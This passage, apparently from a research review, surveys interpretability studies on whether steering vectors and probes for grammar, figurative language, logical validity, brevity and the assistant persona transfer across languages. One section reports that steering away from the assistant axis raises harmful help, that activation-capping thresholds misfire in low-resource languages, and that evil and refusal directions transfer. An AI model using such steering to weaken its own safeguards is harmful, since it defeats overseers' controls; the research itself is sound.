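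Boguraev and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of the same directions on other words. If a direction trained on *is* and *are* represents number, it should also shift the preference between *has* and *have*, or between Spanish *tiene* and *tienen*. For verb number, this transfer again exceeded both controls everywhere. For missing objects, the transfer at most positions was not significantly greater than the effect on unrelated words. They could not test gender this way because most languages have no alternative to *he* and *she* that would fit the sentences.

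They also argue, less convincingly, that word translation would not explain why transfer is stronger between languages with similar grammar. Similar languages tend to have similar vocabularies, and the researchers' own measurements show that grammatical similarity correlates with shared tokens and related words. A model might align French words with Spanish ones better than with Persian ones. Transfer between languages with different scripts rules out spelling as the only explanation, but the success with *has* and *have* is much stronger evidence for grammar.

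### Does transfer weaken with distance?

To measure the effect of grammatical similarity, Boguraev and colleagues represented each language as a list of syntactic traits from a typological database and computed the distance between lists. They predicted the effect of each swap from this distance and the model's size, with a separate baseline for each model, source language and target language. The table shows the change in log odds-ratio for each one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

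| Construction | Early position | Middle position | Late position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | −0.58 (subject) | −0.56 (preposition) | −0.43 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 (name) | −0.32 (verb) | −0.50 (*because*) |
| Missing object | −0.54 (*that* or *what*) | −0.78 (pronoun) | −1.04 (verb) |

All nine coefficients are negative and significant. Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra standard deviation of distance divides the change in odds by about 1.4 at the position where distance has the weakest effect and by about 2.8 where it has the strongest. In larger models, distance mattered slightly more at some positions in the two agreement tasks.

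Language family explained less. For verb number, transfer within a family was stronger than transfer overall in all four models at the preposition, but in only some of them at the two nouns. For missing objects, family made no significant difference. When the researchers grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, the Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages roughly clustered by family, but the clusters overlapped.

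*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) supports transfer but casts doubt on the effect of distance. Rahbar trained a probe in each of 17 languages to recognise correct agreement at the verb, using the middle layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM. The probes' directions therefore encode whether the agreement is correct, not whether the subject is plural. Adding a language's own direction increased the model's preference for grammatical sentences by 6.21 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than adding a random direction did. For directions from other languages, the increase averaged 2.85 nats more than for random directions, a factor of about 17 in relative probability, and it was larger than for random directions in 223 of 272 language pairs.

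This advantage seemed to shrink as grammatical distance grew (correlation −0.22). If the 272 pairs were independent, the result would be highly significant ($p = 0.0006$). But every language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of them. When Rahbar instead shuffled the languages and recalculated the correlation, $p$ rose to 0.155.

Another problem is that the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic were no better than chance even in their own languages. Poor transfer from Hindi, for example, could therefore reflect a poor Hindi probe. These four were among the five languages most distant from the rest. The correlation between probe transfer and distance was −0.66 across all 17 languages and −0.47 without them, although leaving out distant languages narrows the range of distances, which can itself weaken a correlation.

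The separate baselines in Boguraev and colleagues' regression help with both problems because they allow for source languages whose directions are weak everywhere and target languages that are easy to influence. But the researchers could fit only a version in which distance has the same effect for every language, so the results may still look more significant than they are. They also don't specify whether they left out swaps within a single language, where the distance is zero and the effect is normally largest. Including those swaps could create part of the slope.

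Rahbar's null result does not refute the gradient either. Rahbar tested only 17 languages, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, and edited a different property at only one layer. Shuffling the languages in Boguraev and colleagues' data, with same-language pairs removed, would be a fairer test. For now, the evidence that agreement edits transfer is much stronger than the evidence that transfer declines with distance.

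### What would show a single mechanism

A model could learn separate mechanisms for English and Spanish that look alike because they solve the same problem. This happens across separate networks, since Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head that writes the subject's number along one direction. Finding similar heads, attention patterns or layers for two languages is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the same mechanism for both.

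Successful swaps also don't show that the same heads compute agreement in different languages, because Boguraev and colleagues edited the residual stream, which combines the output of all earlier heads. Ferrando and Costa-jussà come closest to showing that languages use the same head and the same direction for agreement, but only for one pair of languages.

A stronger test would transfer the number signal between languages at the head. A researcher could take the output of Gemma's layer-13 head on an English plural prompt and copy only its component along the number direction into the same head's output on a Spanish singular prompt. If the model then changed *está* to *están*, that head would be using the same code for number in both languages. The test should also run from Spanish to English and between languages other than English, such as Spanish and Russian.

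The researcher would also need to know whether the head is the main route in both languages. One way is to change the subject from singular to plural but hold the head's output at its singular value, then compute

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{change in verb preference with the head held fixed}}{\text{change in verb preference with nothing held fixed}}$$

If $B$ is near 1, nearly all the information about number passes through that head. A value of 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Spanish would mean that the model relies mostly on other routes in Spanish, even if the head's signal works perfectly in both languages. Repeating the measurement on the later neurons would show how much of the reading is shared. In Gemma 2B, the layer-17 neuron for non-English plurals suggests that the degree of sharing differs between writing the signal and reading it.

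Testing languages with different number categories could help show whether a model uses one shared mechanism or two similar ones. Boguraev and colleagues mention Arabic, which has a singular, a plural and a *dual* for exactly two, and note that the extra category might disrupt transfer from English. Suppose the model reuses the English distinction between one and more than one for Arabic, and adds a separate signal for "exactly two". Copying only the English number component from a dual sentence into a singular one should then make the model write a plural verb, although neither sentence calls for one. If the model had an independent mechanism for Arabic, there would be no reason to expect this mistake.

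## Do behavioural steering vectors found in one language work in others?

Researchers also steer properties that are less clear-cut than subject-verb agreement, such as how brief a model's output is, how often it uses metaphor, or how firmly the model stays in the role of a helpful assistant. They usually do this by adding a vector to the model's activations, and they usually extract that vector from English.

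To extract a behavioural steering vector, a researcher needs two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) extracts a vector for brevity from 540 English prompts and a copy of each with an instruction such as "Be concise" added at the end. The vector is the average activation at the last token of the copies minus the average at the last token of the originals.

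Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the language, a part for the topic and a part for the behaviour. The averages of the two sets then contain the same English part and the same mixture of topics, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the behaviour. This is why an English vector might work in Korean. But the subtraction can't remove anything specific to how the model represents brevity in English, because only one of the two sets contains it.

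### Measuring transfer

The two comparisons that any cross-lingual edit needs, with a random vector and with the target language's own, fit into one ratio:

$$Q = \frac{B_{\text{other}} - B_{\text{random}}}{B_{\text{own}} - B_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $B$ is how often the behaviour appears in the target language after adding another language's vector, a random vector or the target language's own. If $Q$ is 1, the other language's vector works as well as the target language's own, and if it is 0, it works no better than a random vector. The three vectors should have the same length, and the text should stay equally fluent, because a vector from another language that has to be scaled up to work may damage the text more. Few studies measure all of this.

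### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Figurative language seems a hard test of transfer, because idioms in particular belong to one language. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested whether steering vectors for it transfer, using English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each language and figure of speech, they subtracted the average activation for literal image captions from the average for up to 500 figurative examples. They then asked four models to continue a literal caption, without mentioning style, and added the vector at every token of the prompt. They scaled the vector to the length of a typical activation at that layer. Another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and agreed with a human annotator on 93.5 per cent of 800 outputs.

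Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure, vectors from other languages raised the average rate from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. There were statistically significant increases in 233 combinations and decreases in 6. The table gives the percentage rates for Qwen3-8B and the ratio $Q$ calculated from them.

| Target language | No vector | Random | Own | Other languages' | $Q$ |
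|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 0.7 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 1.6 |

The Bengali ratio of about 0.3 in Ministral-3-8B means little, because even Bengali's own vector hardly worked. It raised the rate from 8.3 to 20.6 per cent, while other languages' vectors raised it to 13.3 per cent.

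More surprisingly, borrowed vectors beat the native one in English, Spanish and German. In German, part of the reason may be that the metaphor and irony vectors came from only 200 examples each. But Liu and colleagues also ran a test that suggests the part the vectors share helps explain the result. For each target language, they averaged the other languages' vectors for the same figure of speech. They also removed the component along that average from the target's own vector and scaled the remainder back up to full length.

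In English, the average of the other languages' vectors gave 29.8 per cent, compared with 21.9 for English's own vector. The English remainder gave 8.6, below the rate with no vector. Across the four models, the average matched or beat the native vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the remainder did worse than the native vector in all 24. This is expected if the models respond mainly to a shared component, which averaging makes stand out, as it did in concept patching.

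The Chinese and Italian remainders were exceptions, still producing 24.2 and 19.5 per cent in Qwen3-8B, far more than with no vector. These two languages therefore seem to have effective directions that the others lack. Scaling up the remainders exaggerates their contribution to the original vectors, but remainders the model didn't use couldn't have this effect.

It is less certain what the shared component represents. The figurative examples came from different kinds of text than the literal captions, so the vector could partly represent the difference between captions and other text. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, the average gains remained positive. However, in English and Chinese, steering with the average of the vectors for the other figures of speech also increased the intended one, so some of the effect is probably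 a general shift towards more expressive writing. Metaphor accounts for most of the effect, with an average gain of 17.2 points, against 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

A steering vector derived from Spanish idioms made Llama more likely to use an idiom, but the idioms it produced were English, not Spanish. For example, it wrote that a boy "grinned from ear to ear".

Steering made the text less coherent on average, but the share of outputs that were both figurative and at least understandable still rose in all four models. The gain therefore doesn't come only from incoherent text that a judge mistook for poetry. Leino and Karlgren (2025) had also found that such vectors could control style across languages.

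### English vectors for logical validity

Models, like people, tend to accept an argument whose conclusion sounds true. They may also reject the valid argument "No reptiles are pets; all snakes are reptiles; so no snakes are pets" because people do keep snakes. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to correct this bias by computing steering vectors from English syllogisms and applying them to translations into nine languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

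Their simplest method has two steps. A probe trained on English activations first classifies the argument as valid or invalid. The method then moves the activation $h$ towards $C$, the average activation of English arguments in that class:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(C - h)$$

The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over the nine languages.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Accuracy of the English probe | Steered accuracy where the probe was right |
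|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.4 | 82.3 | 91.7 | 97.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 100.0 |

Maraia and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 36 per cent. This is the relative increase for Llama, which rose from 58.9 to 80.3 per cent over all ten languages, or by about 21 percentage points.

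The gains are large, but it is doubtful that the vectors improved the models' reasoning. With $\alpha = 1$, the value that Maraia and colleagues used, the formula gives $h' = C$. This replaces the original activation entirely, so the only information about the argument in the new activation is the probe's prediction. In all four models, the steered accuracy is also lower than the probe's, so reporting the probe's prediction directly would have been more accurate than steering.

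The last column is more informative about sharing. When the probe was right, moving the activation to an English average almost always made the model give the corresponding answer in another language. So the English averages contain something that these models use to answer in Bengali or Russian. It may be the logical property of validity, or just the answer "valid" that the model is about to give. Maraia and colleagues computed the averages only from arguments that the model had judged correctly, so validity and the model's answer always matched. Averages computed from arguments that the model misjudged could separate them.

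The results in the weakest languages are consistent with this account. In Mistral, steering raised accuracy in French from 63.5 to 85.7 per cent but lowered it in Telugu from 58.6 to 49.6, which is no better than guessing. An English probe that can't detect validity in Telugu would have that effect. Steering raised Llama's accuracy in Telugu by 10 points, so the method can work in that language.

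Maraia and colleagues also trained small neural networks to turn the activation for a concrete argument into the one for its abstract form, in which X and Y replace words such as "flowers" and "plants". In Mistral, where the probe was right, one network was accurate on 92 per cent of English arguments but only 48 per cent of those in other languages. A purely linear version was accurate on 82 per cent in English and 76 per cent in other languages. The first network had apparently learned details of the English activations that don't hold in other languages. In Llama neither version worked even in English, so their failure in other languages isn't evidence of whether the languages share structure.

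The study does not report steering with vectors from the target languages or with random vectors, so $Q$ is unknown. It measures fluency by perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), which rose by only about 2 per cent with the simple method on Wikipedia articles in other languages. That is surprisingly little for an edit that overwrites activations, which suggests that the code applies the edit less drastically than the formula specifies. The articles were in six of the nine languages, all but Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

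### A behaviour and a language at once

Kang and colleagues combined their English brevity vector with a language vector to make a model answer an English question briefly in German, Korean or one of seven other languages. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, that was layer 6 for the language vector and layer 14 for the brevity vector.

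The two vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. At a single layer, this guarantees that they don't interfere directly. If $v_L$ and $v_C$ are perpendicular and of length 1, then

$$(h + \alpha v_L + \beta v_C)\cdot v_C = h \cdot v_C + \beta$$

and the language vector has no influence on the position along the brevity direction. It also means that the English brevity vector carries little tendency to write in English, as the subtraction argument predicts. But the later layers are nonlinear, so perpendicular vectors can still interact.

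In practice the combination was mediocre. Kang and colleagues scored each set of answers by the harmonic mean of three measures: the share in the target language, relevance, and how much shorter the answers were than unsteered ones. For all four models (two Llama and two Qwen), steering scored lower on average than a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language. One output that they present as a success is Llama's German answer, about ten words long, to an English question about how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It gets the gender of two nouns wrong ("Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit") and ignores herd immunity.

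Some of the variation between languages may come from the study measuring length in tokens. If a brief answer takes 100 tokens in English and the unsteered answer took 400, the shortening score is 0.75. An equally brief answer in a language whose words split into twice as many tokens scores 0.5. This should affect prompted answers too, so it doesn't explain why prompting did better. The experiment also didn't include brevity vectors from the other languages, so it can't show whether the English vector was the weak part.

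### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of one behavioural direction across languages. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and used the *assistant axis*, which earlier researchers had defined in English. To compute it, they asked the model 50 questions with no role and again as each of 30 characters, such as an alien, a doctor or a prisoner. They kept only the character responses in which the model fully played the role. The axis is the average activation without a role minus the average when playing a character. They repeated this with translated prompts in 30 other languages.

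The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Similarity tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (rank correlation 0.774). The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). The table groups the languages by their share of pages.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine to English | Mean cosine, second method | Responses fully in character |
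|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
| 0.1–1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

The second method contrasts the default assistant with only five characters from the far end of the axis. It gives the same ranking but noticeably higher similarities. The cosine of 0.58 therefore depends on the characters in the comparison as well as on how Qwen represents assistants in Tamil or Swahili, so the ranking is better supported than the individual values.

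The last column suggests another reason for the trend. The model stayed in character much less often in languages with little text, so fewer responses contributed to those axes. Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the responses, in character or not, and the correlation stayed at 0.774. This equalises the amount of data but doesn't correct for the model's weaker role-play in languages such as Swahili. Languages whose text splits into more tokens also had lower cosines, even after allowing for web share, although web share remained a significant predictor.

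The Chinese axis was again the exception. Its cosine similarity to the English axis was only 0.621, and its average similarity to the other languages' axes was 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those other languages. The model therefore separates assistant from character along a somewhat different direction in Chinese. It also separates them more sharply, since the Chinese axis was the longest.

### How much of the difference is noise?

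Each axis is an estimate from a limited number of responses, and errors in two estimates lower their similarity even if the true directions are identical. The size of this effect can be calculated from repeated extractions. Write an estimate as $\hat v = v + \varepsilon$, where $v$ is the true axis and $\varepsilon$ is random error. In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost perpendicular to the axis and to one another. Two extractions in the same language then have a cosine of

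$$r = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}$$

and two extractions in different languages have

$$\cos(\hat v_E, \hat v_S) = \cos(v_E, v_S)\,\sqrt{r_E\, r_S}$$

Yoo and colleagues extracted the English axis twice and the Swahili axis twice. The repeats agreed at 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili. If the true axes were identical, the measured cosine should be about

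$$\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$$

The measured cosine was 0.378. Dividing by 0.93 to correct for noise gives an estimate of 0.41 for the true cosine, or an angle of about 66 degrees. Noise alone would explain the measured value only if repeated Swahili extractions had a cosine of about 0.15 with each other.

The correction covers only errors that differ between runs. A poor translation of a question would distort both Swahili runs in the same way and look like a real difference between languages. No native speaker had checked the machine-translated prompts, so translation errors could still account for part of the remaining gap.

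### Why a low cosine can coexist with working transfer

A cosine of 0.41 sounds like a bad omen for steering Swahili with the English axis. But the effect on the output depends on the direction $u$ to which the later layers respond. To a first approximation, with both vectors scaled to length 1, the English axis has

$$\frac{u \cdot \hat v_E}{u \cdot \hat v_S}$$

times the effect of the Swahili one. If the model reads Swahili activations along exactly the Swahili axis, this is 0.41. But suppose that each axis consists of a shared part and a private part, that the private parts are perpendicular, and that the later layers use only the shared part. Each axis then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64$ with $u$, and the two steer equally well. The cosine between the axes is 0.41 either way.

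Even in the first case, the English axis would work if the researcher steered more strongly. Moving a Swahili activation one unit along its own axis would take about 2.4 units along the English one, which would also move the activation 2.2 units at right angles to the Swahili axis. The reason to compare fluency as well as effect is to find out whether the model still writes good Swahili after that.

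A cosine of 0.41 is far above chance, since two random directions in Qwen3-32B's 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Most axes also seem to represent something similar. Yoo and colleagues decomposed each axis into directions associated with particular output words, and in 26 of the 31 languages the first word selected was "recommendations" or "policies".

Their steering results suggest that most of the effect comes from a part of the axis that the languages share. In nine languages, they used prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, and measured how often it gave useful help with a harmful request. Steering towards the assistant lowered this rate from 51 to 23 per cent. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points. Steering away from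 the assistant raised the rate to 58 per cent, and here the own-language axes had 2.1 points more effect on average. A difference of about 2 points is small relative to the 28-point drop but considerable relative to the 7-point rise. These figures pool all nine languages. If a low cosine weakens transfer, a language-by-language comparison should show the English axis falling furthest short in Swahili.

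### Thresholds transfer worse than directions

The assistant axis has a second use, called *activation capping*. The researcher sets a floor $\tau$ and lifts an activation only if it has drifted below it:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - \hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

In English, the floor is low enough that ordinary answers stay above it, so the edit takes effect only when the model slips out of its role. Yoo and colleagues found that the average ordinary answer fell below the English floor in all 30 other languages they checked, and furthest below in those with the least web text.

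If ordinary answers are at 12 in English and 6 in Swahili, a floor of 10 leaves the typical English answer unchanged but adds 4 units to the Swahili one, although nothing is wrong with it. Plain addition uses no threshold, so the English direction could work perfectly well for steering in Swahili even if the English threshold is useless there. A monitor that raises an alarm below a fixed value would likewise raise constant false alarms in some languages. Researchers can correct for this by measuring a new threshold in each language, which requires only ordinary answers and no new direction.

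### Traits that transfer better one way

*Persona vectors* also introduced steering vectors for individual character traits, namely evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. Evil vectors transfer better from languages with much training text to languages with little than in the opposite direction, according to *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*, a 2026 workshop paper by Juann Kim and Minku Kang that Yoo and colleagues cite.

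*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern with probes. It tested whether a classifier for concepts such as fairness, trained in one language, still worked in another. In Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 billion parameters, transfer ran mostly from high-resource to low-resource languages. In BLOOMZ, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, transfer was roughly equal in both directions, except for languages with extremely little text. So the asymmetry may depend on the training mix.

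Steering vectors for figurative language transferred better from Bengali than from German, although Bengali has far less web text. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while German vectors raised it by only 6.7. Vectors from other languages raised the rate in German by 19.4 points but lowered it in Bengali by 0.6. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found a comparable imbalance in fine-tuning, where training on Hindi or Bengali helped other languages more than training on other languages helped Hindi or Bengali.

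The averages exaggerate the difference between Bengali and German as sources, because each average excludes the source language as a target. Bengali's average leaves out Bengali, the least responsive target, while German's leaves out German, the most responsive. Even if every source worked equally well, the average gains per target language in Qwen3-8B would give Bengali about 13.5 points as a source and German 9.5. This 4-point difference is roughly a third of the observed gap.

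Vectors from other languages may also work poorly in Bengali mainly because a vector can't easily bring out a skill that the model barely has, rather than because the languages lack shared directions. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told Qwen3-8B to use a particular figure of speech in Bengali, it did so only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for Ministral, the model in which borrowed vectors worked best in Bengali.

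Changes to a model's weights can also transfer traits between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) took the weight changes from training on English dialogues with a given personality and added them to Korean and Chinese models, which shifted those models' personalities as intended. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that directions for refusing harmful requests transfer among languages in which safety training worked but have weaker effects in others, and that geometric similarity only partly predicts the effect.

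## Is the shared space neutral between languages, or English?

If an English steering vector works in Spanish, the two languages share something inside the model. We would expect this transfer whether the shared space is neutral or centred on English. Comparing vectors from different source languages, or models trained on different mixtures of languages, is more informative about which it is.

### English words in the middle layers

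Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 80-layer version of Llama 2 as it translated into Chinese. No word stood out in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word for the right answer was more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only in the last ten layers.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers changed nothing inside the model. The lens measures how well an activation matches the vectors that the model uses to score output words, and those vectors may favour English. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how strongly it represents "flower", and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let the output vectors be $(1, 1)$ for *flower* and $(0.6, -1)$ for 花. An activation of $(3, 0)$ belongs to neither language, but it scores 3 for *flower* and 1.8 for 花, so the lens gives the English word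 $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times the probability of the Chinese one. This is consistent with Wendler and colleagues' view that the model's concepts are biased towards English because of the amount of English in its training data.

Bayazit and colleagues found signs of an English bias in OLMo, a model trained mainly on English. At checkpoints between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, they fairly often saw a confident detour through another language when they read the model's activations through its output vocabulary. They rarely saw one when they compared the activations with those typical of each language. They conclude that OLMo separates languages early in training, but that the pathway from activations to words keeps an English bias.

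### English vectors against native ones

Steering avoids this problem because it measures what the model writes. Schut and colleagues chose 72 words, such as *animal* and *bus*, and collected ten sentences and ten prompts for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. The prompts left the topic open, so "They adopted a" could continue with *animal* or *daughter*. They added a topic vector from one of the five languages, along with a language vector to encourage output in the desired language. They counted the output as a success if it contained the intended word and didn't become incoherent or repetitive.

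In all four models, English topic vectors generally worked better than vectors from any other language, including the output language. They also worked over a wider range of layers. This result led Schut and colleagues to reject the idea of a neutral space.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with sentiment. They had Llama 2 and Llama 3 continue 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. Their steering vector was the difference between the middle-layer activations for *Good* and *Bad* in English, *Bueno* and *Malo* in Spanish, or 好 and 坏 in Chinese.

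English words were about as effective as native ones, and sometimes more so. When Llama 2 was steered towards negative Spanish, the English pair lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish pair lowered it only to 0.143. English vectors also did little damage to the text. Steering Llama 2 towards positive Chinese with the Chinese pair raised average perplexity from 15 to 546, whereas with the English pair it was 14. The Chinese pair's perplexity had a standard deviation of 1,544 across ten runs, so the text probably collapsed in only one or two of them.

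This result can be read as support for either view. Wu and colleagues expected similar effects if the shared space is independent of language, although they also think that English anchors it in models trained mostly on English. Schut and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the space is centred on English. The vectors are also crude estimates, because each comes from a single pair of words. 好 can mean "very" or "OK" as well as "good", and 坏 can mean "broken", so the Chinese pair may represent sentiment less cleanly than the English one.

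English does not always work best. When Liu and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards figurative language, vectors from other languages worked better than the English vector, even in English text. For the assistant persona, each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one. In translation prompts, concept representations averaged over several languages worked better than those from a single language, though this could also happen if the shared space were centred on English.

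*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tried to separate a concept from its English form. It took a vector for "antonym" from English prompts and added it to Llama-3.1-70B while the model processed a prompt that mixed Spanish antonym pairs with Spanish-to-English translations. The model produced the Spanish antonym, not the English antonym or the English translation, so the vector doesn't simply mean "write an English antonym". But the prompt also contained Spanish antonyms, and the model could still have found the antonym in an English-like form and translated it into Spanish in the last layers.

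### Pushing a model towards English

If the shared space lies close to English, moving an activation towards English might help the model answer questions in other languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this on six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. For each language $m$, they took 50 multiple-choice questions and their English versions and computed

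$$v_{m \to \text{English}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h(q_i^{\text{English}}) - h(q_i^{m})\right)$$

where $h$ is the activation at the last token of the question. They then added a multiple of this vector while the model answered new questions in language $m$.

Steering made the smallest Gemma model more accurate, and its answers agreed more often with those it gave in English. The best results came at two to three times the vector's length. Steering in the opposite direction made the model much less accurate. Larger models gained less. On two of the three tests, steering seemed to make the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers more consistent with the English ones but less accurate. This difference between smaller and larger models matches the logit lens results, in which smaller models passed through English in their middle layers and larger ones favoured the language of the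 question.

These gains can't show that the shared space is English, because Lim and colleagues assumed that it was closest to English and steered only along the line between English and the question's language. The activations for an English question and its Swahili translation also differ in more than language. The model may process the English question better, so the steering vector could move the model towards a state in which it can answer. Steering Swahili questions towards French or Chinese would help to distinguish these explanations.

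*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compared the effects of English and Chinese in models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The intervention shifted the model's choice of subnetworks towards its usual choice for one of the two languages. Shifting it towards English improved performance by 1.9 per cent on average, and shifting it towards Chinese by 0.7 per cent. The shift towards English helped French, Spanish and Swahili but had no effect on Japanese, which improved with the shift towards Chinese. The study attributes this pattern to linguistic proximity, though Swahili is unrelated to English and shares only its script. A shared space centred on English would not explain why Chinese helps Japanese more than English does.

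English does seem to be a default output language, but this doesn't mean the shared space is English. Schut and colleagues mixed a model's activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Accuracy was generally between the model's accuracies in the two languages, and the models most often answered in English. Srivastav similarly found that steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, but found no consistent asymmetry between Chinese and Spanish. A model could represent a fact in a language-neutral way and still answer in English when the signal for which language to use is ambiguous.

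### Are English vectors just better estimates?

English vectors could also work better because they are less noisy. Estimating a vector from ten sentences leaves plenty of room for error. English words also split into fewer tokens. In Schut and colleagues' data, a target word averaged 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin with Mixtral's tokenizer. With Llama's, the average was 1.4 in English and 1.8 to 2.1 in other languages. GPT-4o wrote the example sentences and native speakers corrected them, but some errors seem to remain, since the French words listed for *sea* include *zoo*. The English lists also include loose matches, such as *rig* and *system* for *computer*.

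The noise correction used for the assistant persona also gives a bound on this effect. If the English and native vectors differ only by random error, their cosine is $\sqrt{r_E r_N}$, where $r_E$ and $r_N$ are the cosines between repeated estimates of each. Each estimate has a cosine of $\sqrt{r}$ with the true direction, so at equal length the English vector's relative effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_E}{r_N}}$$

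Schut and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. At that cosine, the English advantage is largest, at 25 per cent, if the English vector has no error ($r_E = 1$ and $r_N = 0.64$). There is no advantage if both vectors are equally noisy.

Schut and colleagues multiplied all topic vectors by the same number instead of giving them equal length. Random error in a vector therefore doesn't weaken the push towards the topic, but it adds an irrelevant push that can make the text incoherent, which counts as a failure. Any differences in length also remain, and these can favour English even if the languages only partly share a topic's direction. Random error probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the vectors, because adding a language vector made them more similar.

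### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If training data determine the centre of the shared space, that centre should be Chinese in a model trained mainly on Chinese. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan-2 with the logit lens, which decoded the middle layers to Chinese tokens even when the input was English. In BLOOM, which has more balanced training data, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. Translations still had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, so BLOOM's languages appear to share a space that the logit lens doesn't match to any one of them.

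*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found a similar shift for Japanese. Llama 2 passed through English before producing Japanese words, but Swallow, a Llama 2 model trained further on Japanese, also gave Japanese noticeable probability in its middle layers. In LLM-jp, trained on both languages from the start, English almost disappeared when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in blanks. Among the four models Schut and colleagues studied, the share of Mandarin words that passed through English ranged from 71 per cent in Gemma 2 to 41 per cent in Aya 23, the model built for the most languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) interprets this contrast as evidence that balanced training reduces English dominance.

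But the training mixture also shapes the output vocabulary, and that alone could change what the lens shows. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) measured how well the directions that identify a language match the vectors of that language's words. For Chinese, the match was 3.9 per cent in models trained on over 80 per cent English and 16.4 per cent in models trained on about 20 per cent Chinese.

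The better-controlled evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on five languages, varying the share of English from 90 to 20 per cent, and one more on French, German, Arabic and Chinese without any English. They broke the models' computation into features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages:

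$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is language $\ell$'s share of the sequences that activate the feature. A feature active only in French scores 0, and one equally active in all languages gets the maximum.

In every mixture, the middle layers had the most multilingual features, and the model without English had the same pattern. So English isn't necessary for a shared space. The training mixture still mattered, because the overlap between the features of English and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English grew. A model might therefore develop a shared space with any mixture, but one that is closer to the dominant language. The score can't test this, since a feature may be active equally often in five languages and still work best with English input.

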